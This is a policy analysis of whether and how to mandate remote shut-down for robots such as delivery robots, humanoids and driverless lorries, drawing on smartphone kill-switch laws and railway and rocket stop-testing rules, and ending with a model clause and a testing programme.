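At the cost above, supervising 1,000 robots takes about $1.8 million a year. Suppose this prevents 30 injuries a year, each of which would cost the injured person $100,000. The supervision prevents $3 million of harm, so it is worth having. But if the operator would have had to compensate people for only half of that harm, it saves $1.5 million and loses $300,000 a year by supervising properly. If C is the cost of the stop, B the harm it prevents and q the share of that harm the operator would pay for, the operator has a reason to leave out a worthwhile stop whenever:

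qB < C < B

In this example, supervision would save the operator money only if the operator had to pay for more than about 60% of the harm. Bad publicity or losing a permit would also cost the operator money and so strengthen its incentive to supervise, though the risk of losing a permit exists only where permits are issued.

### Equipment now, staff later

In a RAND paper, Vermeer and colleagues argue for acting before robots spread, while designs and standards are still fairly cheap to change. Suppose a stop circuit adds $100 to the price of a new robot but costs $500 to retrofit, including a technician's visit. Fitting it to every robot now is cheaper than waiting if the chance that it will eventually be needed is above 20% (100 ÷ 500).

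Waiting may also leave some robots permanently without remote shut-down, because lawmakers often exempt old equipment, as the European rules largely do. This argument against waiting is much weaker for staffing requirements, since an operator can hire supervisors later at roughly the same wage.

The RAND paper's list of possible mandates includes wireless receivers with safe-shutdown modes and a secure, encrypted connection for authorised human controllers. Robots might also have to carry a beacon that broadcasts their location and status, and a receiver that obeys keep-away signals from places such as oil refineries. Another proposal would allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged in at an authorised charging station. That would prevent a bad update from arriving mid-delivery, but it would delay an urgent fix until the robot returned to a station.

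Vermeer and colleagues list options for restricting what robots can do, but they think most, if not all, would carry an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. They expect malicious builders to ignore bans, and some lawful companies to follow the wording of the rules but not their purpose. They also doubt that inspections can keep up with the number of robots.

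The warning about cost applies mainly to restrictions on abilities such as walking or handling objects. A stop circuit removes none of these abilities, so it should do less economic damage. The warnings about enforcement still apply in full. A company could fit a receiver to every robot but employ nobody to send the stop command, and an inspector who tested five robots each working day would need about 800 years to test a million.

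### The case for waiting

Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that humanoids able to do practical tasks are at least ten years away. He estimates that engineers trained large language models on 100,000 years' worth of data, while the largest humanoid dataset holds about one year's worth. A rule written for today's humanoids might therefore be poorly suited to later ones that can do practical tasks.

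But Goldberg was estimating when humanoids will be useful, and they can injure people before then, for example by falling on a child. Ingold (2026) notes in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that Unitree already sells a home-capable humanoid for $4,900, and that Figure AI, an American competitor, began testing its own in homes in late 2025. Goldberg also said that it was not a bad idea to start thinking about legislation. His estimate doesn't apply to delivery robots, which are already on the pavements.

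The standards are unfinished too. ISO expects to publish its standard for balancing robots around May 2028, and companies that had already built robots to comply with a different law might have to pay for compliance twice. A legislature can avoid much of this by specifying the result and leaving the method to the designer, as the EU machinery law mostly does. That works for a wheeled robot, because engineers already know how to test its brakes and radio link. But inspectors have no agreed way to judge whether a humanoid's stop is safe, which is a good reason to wait for the standard.

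A badly written rule could also cause injuries. If every robot had to cut its power within two seconds, humanoids would fall over and lorries would block motorways. The law should instead require robots to reach a safe state, though some machines may not be able to do this yet. The Unitree G1, for example, often failed to stop safely in simulation. Such a robot should be kept behind a barrier rather than allowed among the public without a remote stop, because a battery or software failure could still stop it at a dangerous moment.

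The security objection is that a compulsory stop channel gives attackers another way in. This objection is strong for offline household robots and fairly weak for commercial fleets, because the added risk depends on the connections a robot already has. If a delivery robot receives software updates over a mobile network, anyone who controls the updates can probably stop it already, so a separate channel that carries only stop commands adds little risk. A vacuum that never goes online would acquire a new weakness.

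### The smartphone precedent

Lawmakers heard the same security objection when they considered kill switches for phones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) covered smartphones made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state. Owners had to be able to lock a stolen phone remotely and unlock it if they recovered it. The lock had to survive a factory reset, and the phone had to prompt its owner to turn it on during setup. Owners could opt out, and emergency calls had to keep working on a locked phone. A shop that knowingly sold a phone without the lock risked a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Models introduced before 2015 were exempt if their makers could not reasonably re-engineer them.

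The industry had offered to do much of this voluntarily. *Bill Analysis* (Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection, 2014) lists 16 companies that had promised that new models would come with a free lock from the same date. The bill's author and sponsor replied that this left too much to individual customers. A thief can't tell which phones have the lock on, so it deters theft only if nearly every phone has it on. The committee's staff compared this to vaccination, which may have to reach 80–95% of people to stop a disease. The law mainly added the prompt during setup to what the companies had promised.

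A coalition of companies called the bill unnecessary and objected to separate rules in each state. Computerworld reported that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, had warned federal regulators that hackers could use a permanent kill switch to disable phones, including those of defence and police officials. California's version had to be reversible, which partly answers that objection. Minnesota's bill required a kill switch to work even on a phone that was turned off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Kill Switch MN Legislation Letter* (2014) called this a "remote on-switch" and warned that it could become a back door for hackers or government surveillance. A San Francisco prosecutor's spokesman, quoted by the Consumer Federation of California, said that the makers of 97% of American smartphones eventually dropped their opposition to the California bill, but that CTIA did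 not.

In the year after Apple introduced its lock in September 2013, iPhone thefts fell by a quarter in New York and by 40% in San Francisco, according to Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015). eWeek reported Consumer Reports estimates of 3.1 million phone thefts nationally in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, and took the drop as early evidence that the kill-switch law was working.

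The California law can't have directly caused the fall in smartphone thefts, because its requirement didn't apply until July 2015. The prospect of a law may have led manufacturers to act sooner, but nobody can tell from these figures how large that effect was. Other things changed too. For example, San Francisco's transit agency reported a 77% fall in smartphone thefts after more police began patrolling its system. The national estimates are also rough, since the committee's analysis gives both 1.6 million and 2.1 million as the Consumer Reports figure for 2012.

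Comparing brands gives better evidence for the lock itself. The Verge Today's *Why governments are scrambling to pass smartphone killswitch laws* reports that robberies involving iPhones fell by 38% in San Francisco in the first five months of 2014, while robberies involving Samsung phones rose. Samsung had no comparable built-in lock until April of that year. This suggests the lock deterred thieves from taking iPhones, although some may have taken Samsungs instead. Phone locks probably reduced theft, but the evidence that the law did so is much weaker.

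The comparison between phones and robots fails in several respects. A phone lock protects even people who haven't turned it on, because thieves can't tell which phones are protected. A remote stop on one robot doesn't protect pedestrians from other robots, because deterrence doesn't prevent faults. On this point, the case for a mandate is weaker for robots.

The case for compulsion is stronger for robots than for phones. A phone's buyer is also the likely victim of its theft, and so has every reason to want the lock. The buyer of a delivery robot is seldom the person it knocks down, so it would make no sense to let the operator opt out as a phone owner can. Locking a phone an hour late, or in any position, injures no one, but stopping a robot too late or in the wrong position can. The closest parallel to a robot's safe state is the exemption that kept emergency calls working on a locked phone.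 A care robot similarly needs to keep its grip when the rest of it shuts down.

### Other ways to reduce the harm

If operators paid for all the harm they caused, the operator in the earlier example would save $3 million by spending $1.8 million, so it would need no mandate. Liability law is meant to make operators pay for all of this harm, but in practice they pay for less. Some people never find out whose robot hit them, and others have injuries too small to justify a lawsuit. A claimant may also have to prove that a remote stop would have prevented the injury, using logs that the operator holds. A start-up can go bankrupt before it pays.

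Compulsory insurance would deal with the bankruptcy problem, and insurers could charge less for a fleet with a tested stop. They would need a record of past claims to set prices, and a new kind of humanoid has none. Ingold proposes a reporting system that covers near misses as well as injuries, which could give insurers some of the data they lack. He also proposes that companies following a recognised safety framework should be liable only for negligence, while others should be liable whether or not they were careless. He acknowledges that somebody must first define what following the framework means. For a delivery robot, that definition could include a working remote stop.

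Limits on speed and force have a great advantage over remote shut-down because they need no network, supervisor or key. A 50 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s carries about 56 joules of energy, and halving its speed cuts that to 14, although a one-kilometre delivery then takes 22 minutes instead of 11. A slow robot can still pin a person against a wall, so someone must be able to stop it.

An attendant beside the robot can see the danger and reach a stop button within a couple of seconds. At $20 an hour, an attendant costs $200 per robot for a ten-hour day, compared with $5 for remote supervision, so few delivery companies could afford one for long. Using attendants makes more sense for a short trial, or for a humanoid in a care home, where staff are present anyway. In a care home, the button must stop the humanoid without making it fall on the patient.

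Bans on dangerous uses address deliberate misuse rather than accidents. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would prohibit most civilian robots that carry weapons, and would make it a crime to knowingly use a robot to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone. It would not require robots to have a remote stop. An operator whose robot accidentally knocked down a pedestrian would not violate it, because the offences require a person to act knowingly.

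The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Ways and Means Committee the next day. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq suggested that legislators might add it to a large economic development bill. The headline measures in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) do not cover armed robots. Negotiators were still working on that package in mid-November and have until 5 January 2027 to finish, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). An earlier version of the robot bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024), got no further than a House committee.

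A pledge or a voluntary standard binds only the companies that accept it, and the ones that cause the most trouble may not accept it. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and other companies pledged not to weaponise their robots. According to the Mondaq analysis, other people have since sold robots with flamethrowers and have mounted machine guns on robot dogs. Boston Dynamics later testified in favour of the Massachusetts bill.

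### A decision grid

These considerations suggest that whether and when to require remote shut-down should depend on the robot. Ingold proposes sorting robots into tiers by physical ability and autonomy, but his scheme puts robot vacuums and delivery robots in the same tier because neither has arms. At the weights and speeds assumed below, a delivery robot has about 300 times the kinetic energy of a robot vacuum, and it meets people who never agreed to have it around.

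In the grid, therefore, mass and speed, public access, and fleet size indicate how much harm a remote stop could prevent. Connection reliability and the availability of a safe state show whether the stop would work.

| | Robot vacuum | Pavement delivery robot | Factory humanoid | Driverless lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed mass and speed | 4 kg, 0.3 m/s | 50 kg, 1.5 m/s | 65 kg, walking pace | 36 tonnes, 25 m/s |
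| Energy | 0.2 joules | 56 joules | About 570 joules in a fall | 11 million joules |
| Public access | Private home | Open pavement | Trained workers outside a barrier | Public road |
| Fleet | Thousands, with separate owners | Hundreds or more, one operator | Usually a few per site | Dozens or more, one operator |
| Connection | Home network, or none | Mobile, with gaps | Site network, usually good | Mobile, with long gaps |
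| Safe state | Almost anywhere | Most pavements | Exists, but hard to reach reliably | Off the road, if it can get there |
| Compulsory remote stop? | No | Yes | Not while behind barriers | Yes |
| Date or condition | Reconsider if it becomes much heavier or gains an arm | New robots from January 2028, existing ones by January 2029 | Before it works outside barriers, and after a usable standard | Before its first trip without a driver |

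The vacuum does not need a mandatory remote shut-down, because its owner can pick it up. A stop command would also have been a poor remedy for the DJI flaw, which exposed live cameras in people's homes. Rules on passwords and access would do more good.

The case for compulsory remote shut-down is clearest for delivery robots, which are heavy enough to hurt people, work among strangers, and can usually stand still without harming anyone. A January 2028 deadline would fall a year after the European rules begin, so manufacturers that sell in Europe should have the equipment ready. California gave phone makers about 11 months between passing its law and enforcing it. Existing delivery robots already have brakes and a mobile connection, so many may need only a software change, and the extra year allows time to fit a separate stop circuit to the rest. An operator with five robots might reasonably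 send someone to walk beside them instead of staffing a control room.

A mandate would add little for a humanoid behind a barrier, where a worker outside can press a stop button and nobody is close enough to be hit if it falls. It would add more once the barrier is removed. If ISO publishes its standard in May 2028, a requirement for humanoids working outside barriers could begin in the middle of 2029. If the standard is late, humanoids should stay behind barriers. A humanoid sold for use in the home has no barrier and may have children around it, so its maker should have to demonstrate that it can stop safely before the first sale, even though the ISO standard won't cover it.

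Lorries should be covered early because they can cause such large accidents. A remote command is useful for a fault that lasts, such as a damaged trailer that the lorry's own sensors have missed. It can't prevent a sudden collision, because a lorry at 25 m/s travels 250 m while a supervisor takes ten seconds to decide, and another 100 m or so while braking at 3 m/s². The command should tell the lorry to leave the road and stop, and the lorry must be able to do this by itself when it has no signal. Since companies such as Aurora already have remote staff and lorries that can pull over, July 2027 would be a reasonable deadline for vehicles already driving without anyone on board.

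### Who should hold the command

The operator should normally hold the shut-down command. Its supervisors have the video, know the route and are supposed to be on duty whenever the robots are working. But they also work for the company that loses money when a robot stops, so the law should protect a supervisor who stops one in good faith. For a household robot with no operator, the owner should hold the command, as the owner of a phone does.

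The manufacturer may be the first to learn that an update is faulty, and it should have to warn every operator immediately. It doesn't need a permanent power to stop robots it has already sold in order to do that. An operator could agree by contract to let the manufacturer stop the operator's robots for safety faults only, and could withdraw that permission later.

Police officers and firefighters sometimes know about a danger before the supervisor does, so they need a right to demand a stop. A phone number and an identifier on the robot's side would let an officer tell the operator which robot to stop, and the law could oblige the operator to obey. Giving officers and firefighters handsets that can stop any robot is a bad way to provide this right, because some handsets would go missing. If a city issued 2,000 and one in 1,000 went missing each month, it would lose two a month, each able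 to stop every fleet in the city.

Vermeer and colleagues go further and suggest that an "overwatch authority" might take control of robots that are malfunctioning, hijacked or close to a hazard. They compare this with air traffic control. But air traffic controllers instruct pilots and cannot fly the planes themselves, so the comparison better supports a public body that gives orders to robot operators.

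The digital-rights group EFF objected to the California phone bill because it required a way to disable every phone sold in the state. The bill subjected government requests to an existing law on interrupting communications, but EFF worried that this also gave officials a legal route to use the switch. Stopping robotaxis on their way to a demonstration, or a drone filming the police, is at least as great a threat to liberty as cutting off somebody's phone, although stopping a robot carrying lunch is a smaller one. A government order should therefore go through the operator and give a reason that a court can review.

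An operator may be bankrupt or hacked, or may refuse to shut down its robots. If the robots need a heartbeat signal to keep operating, the government would not need its own shut-down key. A regulator could get a court to order whoever hosts the heartbeat server to switch it off, and the robots would bring themselves to a safe state.

National, state and local governments also have to settle which of them gives the order. Amazon wants to fly delivery drones from Westborough, Massachusetts, and 16 state lawmakers have asked the governor to freeze commercial drone applications, according to NEPM's *Quabbin water grabs, killed tax relief and Massachusetts drone battles test Beacon Hill* (2026). The town's voters passed a bylaw on ground safety and left the flights to federal regulators. A similar division would make sense for remote stops. A national rule should set the equipment, so that manufacturers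 don't have to build a different receiver for each state, while local officials should be able to order robots off a street during a fire.

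## Writing the requirement and testing compliance

An operator could satisfy the requirement "robots shall have a kill switch" with a red button on the robot's back or a phone app that takes a minute to connect, and an inspector would have no grounds to object to either. To make the requirement enforceable, its author has to specify which robots it covers, where and how soon they must stop, what they must do when a stop order cannot reach them, who may give that order, and what the operator must record.

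### A model clause for pavement robots

The clause below is an example written for a delivery fleet. No legislature has proposed it, and its numbers suit only robots that move at walking pace.

> This clause applies to every robot that carries goods on a pavement without an attendant within reach. No such robot may exceed 1.5 metres per second there. A stopped robot must stand still with its brakes on, clear of roads, crossings, tram tracks and emergency exits. The robot must stand still within 2 seconds of the supervisor's order. If it is in one of those places, it may take up to 10 seconds to leave first, unless it is touching a person or cannot steer, brake or detect obstacles. A second order must stop it where it is. The control centre must repeat each order until the robot confirms it. A robot that loses its link and receives no valid heartbeat must slow to 0.5 metres per second within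 1.5 seconds and stand still within 3.5 seconds, with the same exception for leaving those places. It may continue when the heartbeat returns. The supervisor on duty may stop any robot without approval, and must stop a robot within 10 seconds of an alarm that it has hit someone. The operator must answer a police officer's or firefighter's call within 30 seconds and send the stop they request within another 30. After an ordered stop, the robot may not move until a person authorised by the operator has checked the cause. After an injury, the regulator must also agree to the robot's release. The operator must log every order, lost link, release and test, with times accurate to 0.1 seconds, and keep the log for five years.

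The requirement includes a speed limit because a time limit alone doesn't determine how far a robot travels before it stops. A robot moving at 3 m/s could also stop within two seconds if it braked hard, but it would travel about 3.5 m instead of 1.2 m.

The two-second limit comes from the time budget worked out earlier, which allows about 0.3 seconds for the network and the robot's electronics and one second for braking. If a wet pavement reduces deceleration to 1 m/s², the same stop takes 1.8 seconds, so a stricter limit would cause robots in good working order to fail on rainy days. The ten-second limit for clearing a road is based on a robot in the middle of a road 20 m wide. It is then 10 m from the kerb and needs about seven seconds to get there, including braking.

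If the link is lost, the clause allows the robot half a second to react, the longest interruption that FME's guidance allows. Slowing to 0.5 m/s takes another 0.7 seconds, so the 1.5-second limit leaves a small margin. The robot can continue at that speed until three seconds after the link is lost, and then takes another third of a second to stop. It travels about 2.4 m in total.

The ten seconds allowed for the supervisor is the weakest number in the clause because it is an assumption. A regulator should replace it with a measured figure after a year of drills. The first 30 seconds allowed for emergency calls come from California's rule for driverless vehicles, and the second 30 are a guess at how long it takes to find the right robot on a screen.

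An error of 0.1 seconds is 5% of the two-second limit, so a disputed stop will rarely depend on it. The log has to be kept long enough for a slow lawsuit, since the Tempe case was in the news more than two years after the accident.

### Prescribing the equipment or the result

Most of the clause prescribes results and leaves the choice of radio and brakes to the designer. The alternative is to prescribe the equipment, as American rail regulators did for many freight trains. An engineer brakes by letting air out of a pipe that runs the length of the train, and a radio unit on the last car can also open the pipe at the rear. The Code of Federal Regulations' *End-of-Train Devices* requires the opening in the unit's valve to be at least three-quarters of an inch across.

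On 4 October 2018, a 105-car Union Pacific train ran away down a long hill near Granite Canyon, Wyoming. NTSB's *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MGRCY04 with a Stationary Train* (2020), the federal investigators' report, explains that something had restricted the air pipe between the ninth and tenth cars. The engineer ordered an emergency stop at 28 mph. A radio command should have applied the brakes from the rear, but it never arrived. Five minutes later, the train hit a stationary one at about 55 mph, killing the engineer and conductor.

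Both radio units worked when investigators tested them afterwards. The length of the train, the curves and the hills had blocked the signal. The railway had fitted the required device, but nobody had to show that a command would reach the last car on that hill. Union Pacific later installed 26 radio repeaters there, according to the trade magazine Trains.

The front unit was also designed to stop repeating an unanswered command after two minutes, unless the engineer sent it again. On another Union Pacific train seven weeks later, the first two radio commands failed and the third worked. The NTSB recommended repeating the command until the rear unit receives it, so paragraph 3 of the model clause requires the same.

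One number in the rail rules shows how a limit can go wrong. In 1994 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed that trains check the radio link every 10 minutes. Two years later it said that it had meant 10 seconds. Manufacturers replied that their devices couldn't do this and that the batteries would soon run down, so 10 minutes stayed. The crew gets a warning only after the routine check and three retries have failed:

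10 min + 15 s + 6 min + 15 s = 16 min 30 s

This limit reflects how the existing devices worked, not how quickly a train can run away. It is more than three times as long as the whole emergency in Wyoming.

Rules that require a result can fail because nobody knows how to prove compliance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, replaced several sets of rules with a single one, saying this would give companies more flexibility. *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to design safety-critical systems so that "no credible fault can lead to increased risk to the public". That goal is sensible, but it doesn't specify a test for an engineer to run.

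FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) proposes one way to prove compliance for systems that end a flight when a rocket goes off course. The FAA had published guidance on neighbouring rules in 2021, but this circular was still a draft in May 2025. In the meantime, a company had to propose its own method of compliance and persuade the FAA to accept it.

A robot regulator can avoid both failures by requiring a result and specifying the test that proves it. A few equipment requirements are still worthwhile where no practical test would be enough. For example, timing a shut-down doesn't show whether robots share a key, so the law should require a separate key for each robot.

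### How railways and rocket companies test a stop

In May 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design and performance standards for two-way end-of-train devices* still required a stop command to open the train's rear valve within one second. Rocket companies test more of the command chain. The Code's *General* and the sections that follow it, as of February 2026, describe a test for each launch that runs from the safety crew's controls to every transmitter and includes the delay between the two.

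| What the company tests | When | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Train's rear brake unit | Each time someone installs it | It can start emergency braking, and the front and rear pressure readings differ by at most 3 psi |
| Train's radio link | At least every 10 minutes | The rear unit answers |
| Train's radio equipment | At least every 368 days | It meets the manufacturer's specifications |
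| Rocket's switch between transmitters | No earlier than 24 hours before flight | The system or crew can select the right transmitter |
| Rocket's command path | For each launch, and after any modification | Every critical measurement meets its specification |

If a train's radio link fails during a trip, the train may not exceed 30 mph, and it may not start down a long, steep grade without another way to brake from the rear. This rule is a useful model for robots because it covers what happens after a failed test.

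The FAA draft adds that a company should test the whole flight-termination system no earlier than 14 days before the first launch date. The company must repeat the test if lightning strikes or somebody unplugs a connector. Receivers need certification every 180 days, and the company must report a failed test within one day.

Test intervals help only if people follow them. Six of the cars the Wyoming train picked up that day were overdue for a brake test that the law requires every five years, one by almost two years. Workers had also tested the rear unit before the locomotives were coupled to the train, so that test couldn't show whether a command from the lead locomotive would reach a unit two kilometres behind it.

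### A test programme for a delivery fleet

Testing should begin on a bench, with the robot's wheels off the ground. Engineers can crash the driving software, unplug the receiver, and drain the battery, and each time the wheels should stop within the limit. They should also send the robot a forged stop command, an old recording of a real one, and a command meant for another robot, all of which it should ignore. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operations requiring use of two-way end-of-train devices* (2011) sets a similar rule for railways, where a rear unit may respond only to commands from its own front unit.

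Field tests should take place where reception is worst, which the operator can find from its records of lost heartbeats. The robot should be loaded and driving downhill at full speed in the rain when it receives the shut-down order. The tester should time the stop with a separate camera, because a robot with a faulty clock would record the wrong time. The rocket rules similarly require measuring equipment that isn't physically connected to the command system.

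Another field test checks what the robot does before it loses contact. SMART Union's *NTSB issues safety recommendation to Class Is, short lines* reports that, after the Wyoming accident, the NTSB advised railways to check a train's communication link before the train crests a hill. A robot can check its own link before it enters an underpass. To test this, the tester weakens the signal as the robot approaches, and the robot should wait outside.

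Unannounced drills test the supervisor. An inspector could arrange for a robot to hit a padded dummy on a closed stretch of pavement, late in a shift, without telling the control room. The supervisor has ten seconds from the alarm to send the order, and the robot has two more seconds to stop. Some drills should begin with a phone call from a police officer, which also tests whether anyone answers and can identify the robot.

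Frequent drills could make supervisors more attentive. In the earlier example of 60 false alarms a day, three daily drills would raise the share of alarms that should lead to a stop from 1.6% to about 6%. The drill alarms must look like any other alarm, or supervisors will learn to recognise them.

Software updates need their own tests. Rocket companies that redesign software must repeat all the acceptance tests. A delivery company could run the bench tests automatically on every new version. It could then update 20 robots and stop each one on the street before updating the rest in the same stages as a restart.

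### How many tests are enough

Suppose each stop works with probability R, and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is Rⁿ. To show a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough flawless tests to make that chance 5% or less for a system that only just reaches R:

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln R

For R = 0.99 this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 tests.

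| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Tests if none may fail | Tests if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If the fleet has one dangerous deviation a day, a 99% reliable stop fails about once every 100 days, and a 99.9% reliable one about once every three years. A regulator could reasonably require 99% reliability before approving the fleet and 99.9% within its first year.

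Requiring a flawless record can reject a good system. A stop that works 99.9% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests. Allowing one failure in 473 tests cuts its chance of rejection to 8% at the same confidence level. The operator has to choose the rule before testing begins, and every test has to count. A stop that is exactly 99% reliable gets through 299 tests without a failure once in 20 attempts on average, so an operator who could discard failed batches would eventually pass.

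Stopping all 1,000 robots at once tests every robot's brakes, but it tests the server that sends the commands only once. If the 1,000 stops were independent trials, they would show a reliability of 99.7%, but they all depend on the same server and mobile network on the same afternoon. Suppose the server is out of order 2% of the time. There is a 98% chance that it will be working during the drill, and every robot might then stop. A supervisor who needed to stop a robot at a random moment would still fail at least 2% of the time.

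Spreading the tests out solves most of this. If the operator stops ten randomly chosen robots a day, about an hour apart, it completes 300 tests in 30 days and 3,000 in 300 days. Each robot is tested about every 100 days. If server faults last all day, an hour between tests may not be long enough, and the ten tests on a day with a fault count as roughly one.

Each update to the stop software restarts the test count. With ten tests a day and a new version every month, an operator would collect about 300 tests per version, enough to show 99% reliability but never 99.9%. The count rarely restarts if the robot has a separate stop circuit.

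According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a rocket's command system must have a predicted reliability of 99.9% at 95% confidence, which companies show with a statistical model of the parts. Showing it by trial would mean destroying 2,995 rockets without a single failure of the command system. The FAA draft allows 90% for less dangerous flights and typically calls for tests on one to three sample units. Delivery companies don't have the same reason to avoid repeated trials, because a test stop takes only a few seconds.

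Operators can run fewer drills than robot tests, but 29 successful drills in a row would show that supervisors respond in time in at least 90% of cases. At three a day, that takes ten days. The operator should spread the drills across shifts and people, since 29 drills with the best supervisor would reveal little about the night staff.

### When compliance exists only on paper

An operator can hold a certificate for every robot and still be unable to stop one. These are likely ways for that to happen:

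| Failure | Why nobody notices | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup link has never carried a stop command | The main link nearly always works | Switching off the main link during a test |
| Supervisors have muted an alarm | A quiet screen looks like a safe fleet | Fewer alarms than the bumps in the robots' own logs, or a drill that nobody answers |
| Stop works only on idle robots | Staff test them at the depot | Logged speed is zero in every test |
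| Stop key has expired | Heartbeats still arrive under a different key | A signed test command, or a bench robot with its clock set a year ahead |

The radio command in Wyoming was a backup for the air pipe, and it failed in the one emergency that required it. An operator should therefore log every order that needed a second attempt, even if the robot eventually stopped. Similarly, the launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Support systems* (2012) require test reports to identify trends in failures as well as individual failures.

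Expired keys are easy to prevent but could affect the whole fleet. If an operator issues 1,000 one-year keys on the same day, every robot will start rejecting stop commands on the same day a year later. If the expiry dates are spread over the year, only about three keys will expire each day. The operator can also sign the heartbeat and the stop command with the same key. A robot whose key has expired will then reject the heartbeat and stop by itself, which is inconvenient but alerts the operator to the problem.

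Pandey and colleagues list an unavailable emergency stop as a separate hazard, alongside failed brakes, and a regulator should too. A robot that fails its stop test should stay off the street until it passes. If the fault is in the server, no robot in the fleet has a working remote stop, so the operator should bring them all in.
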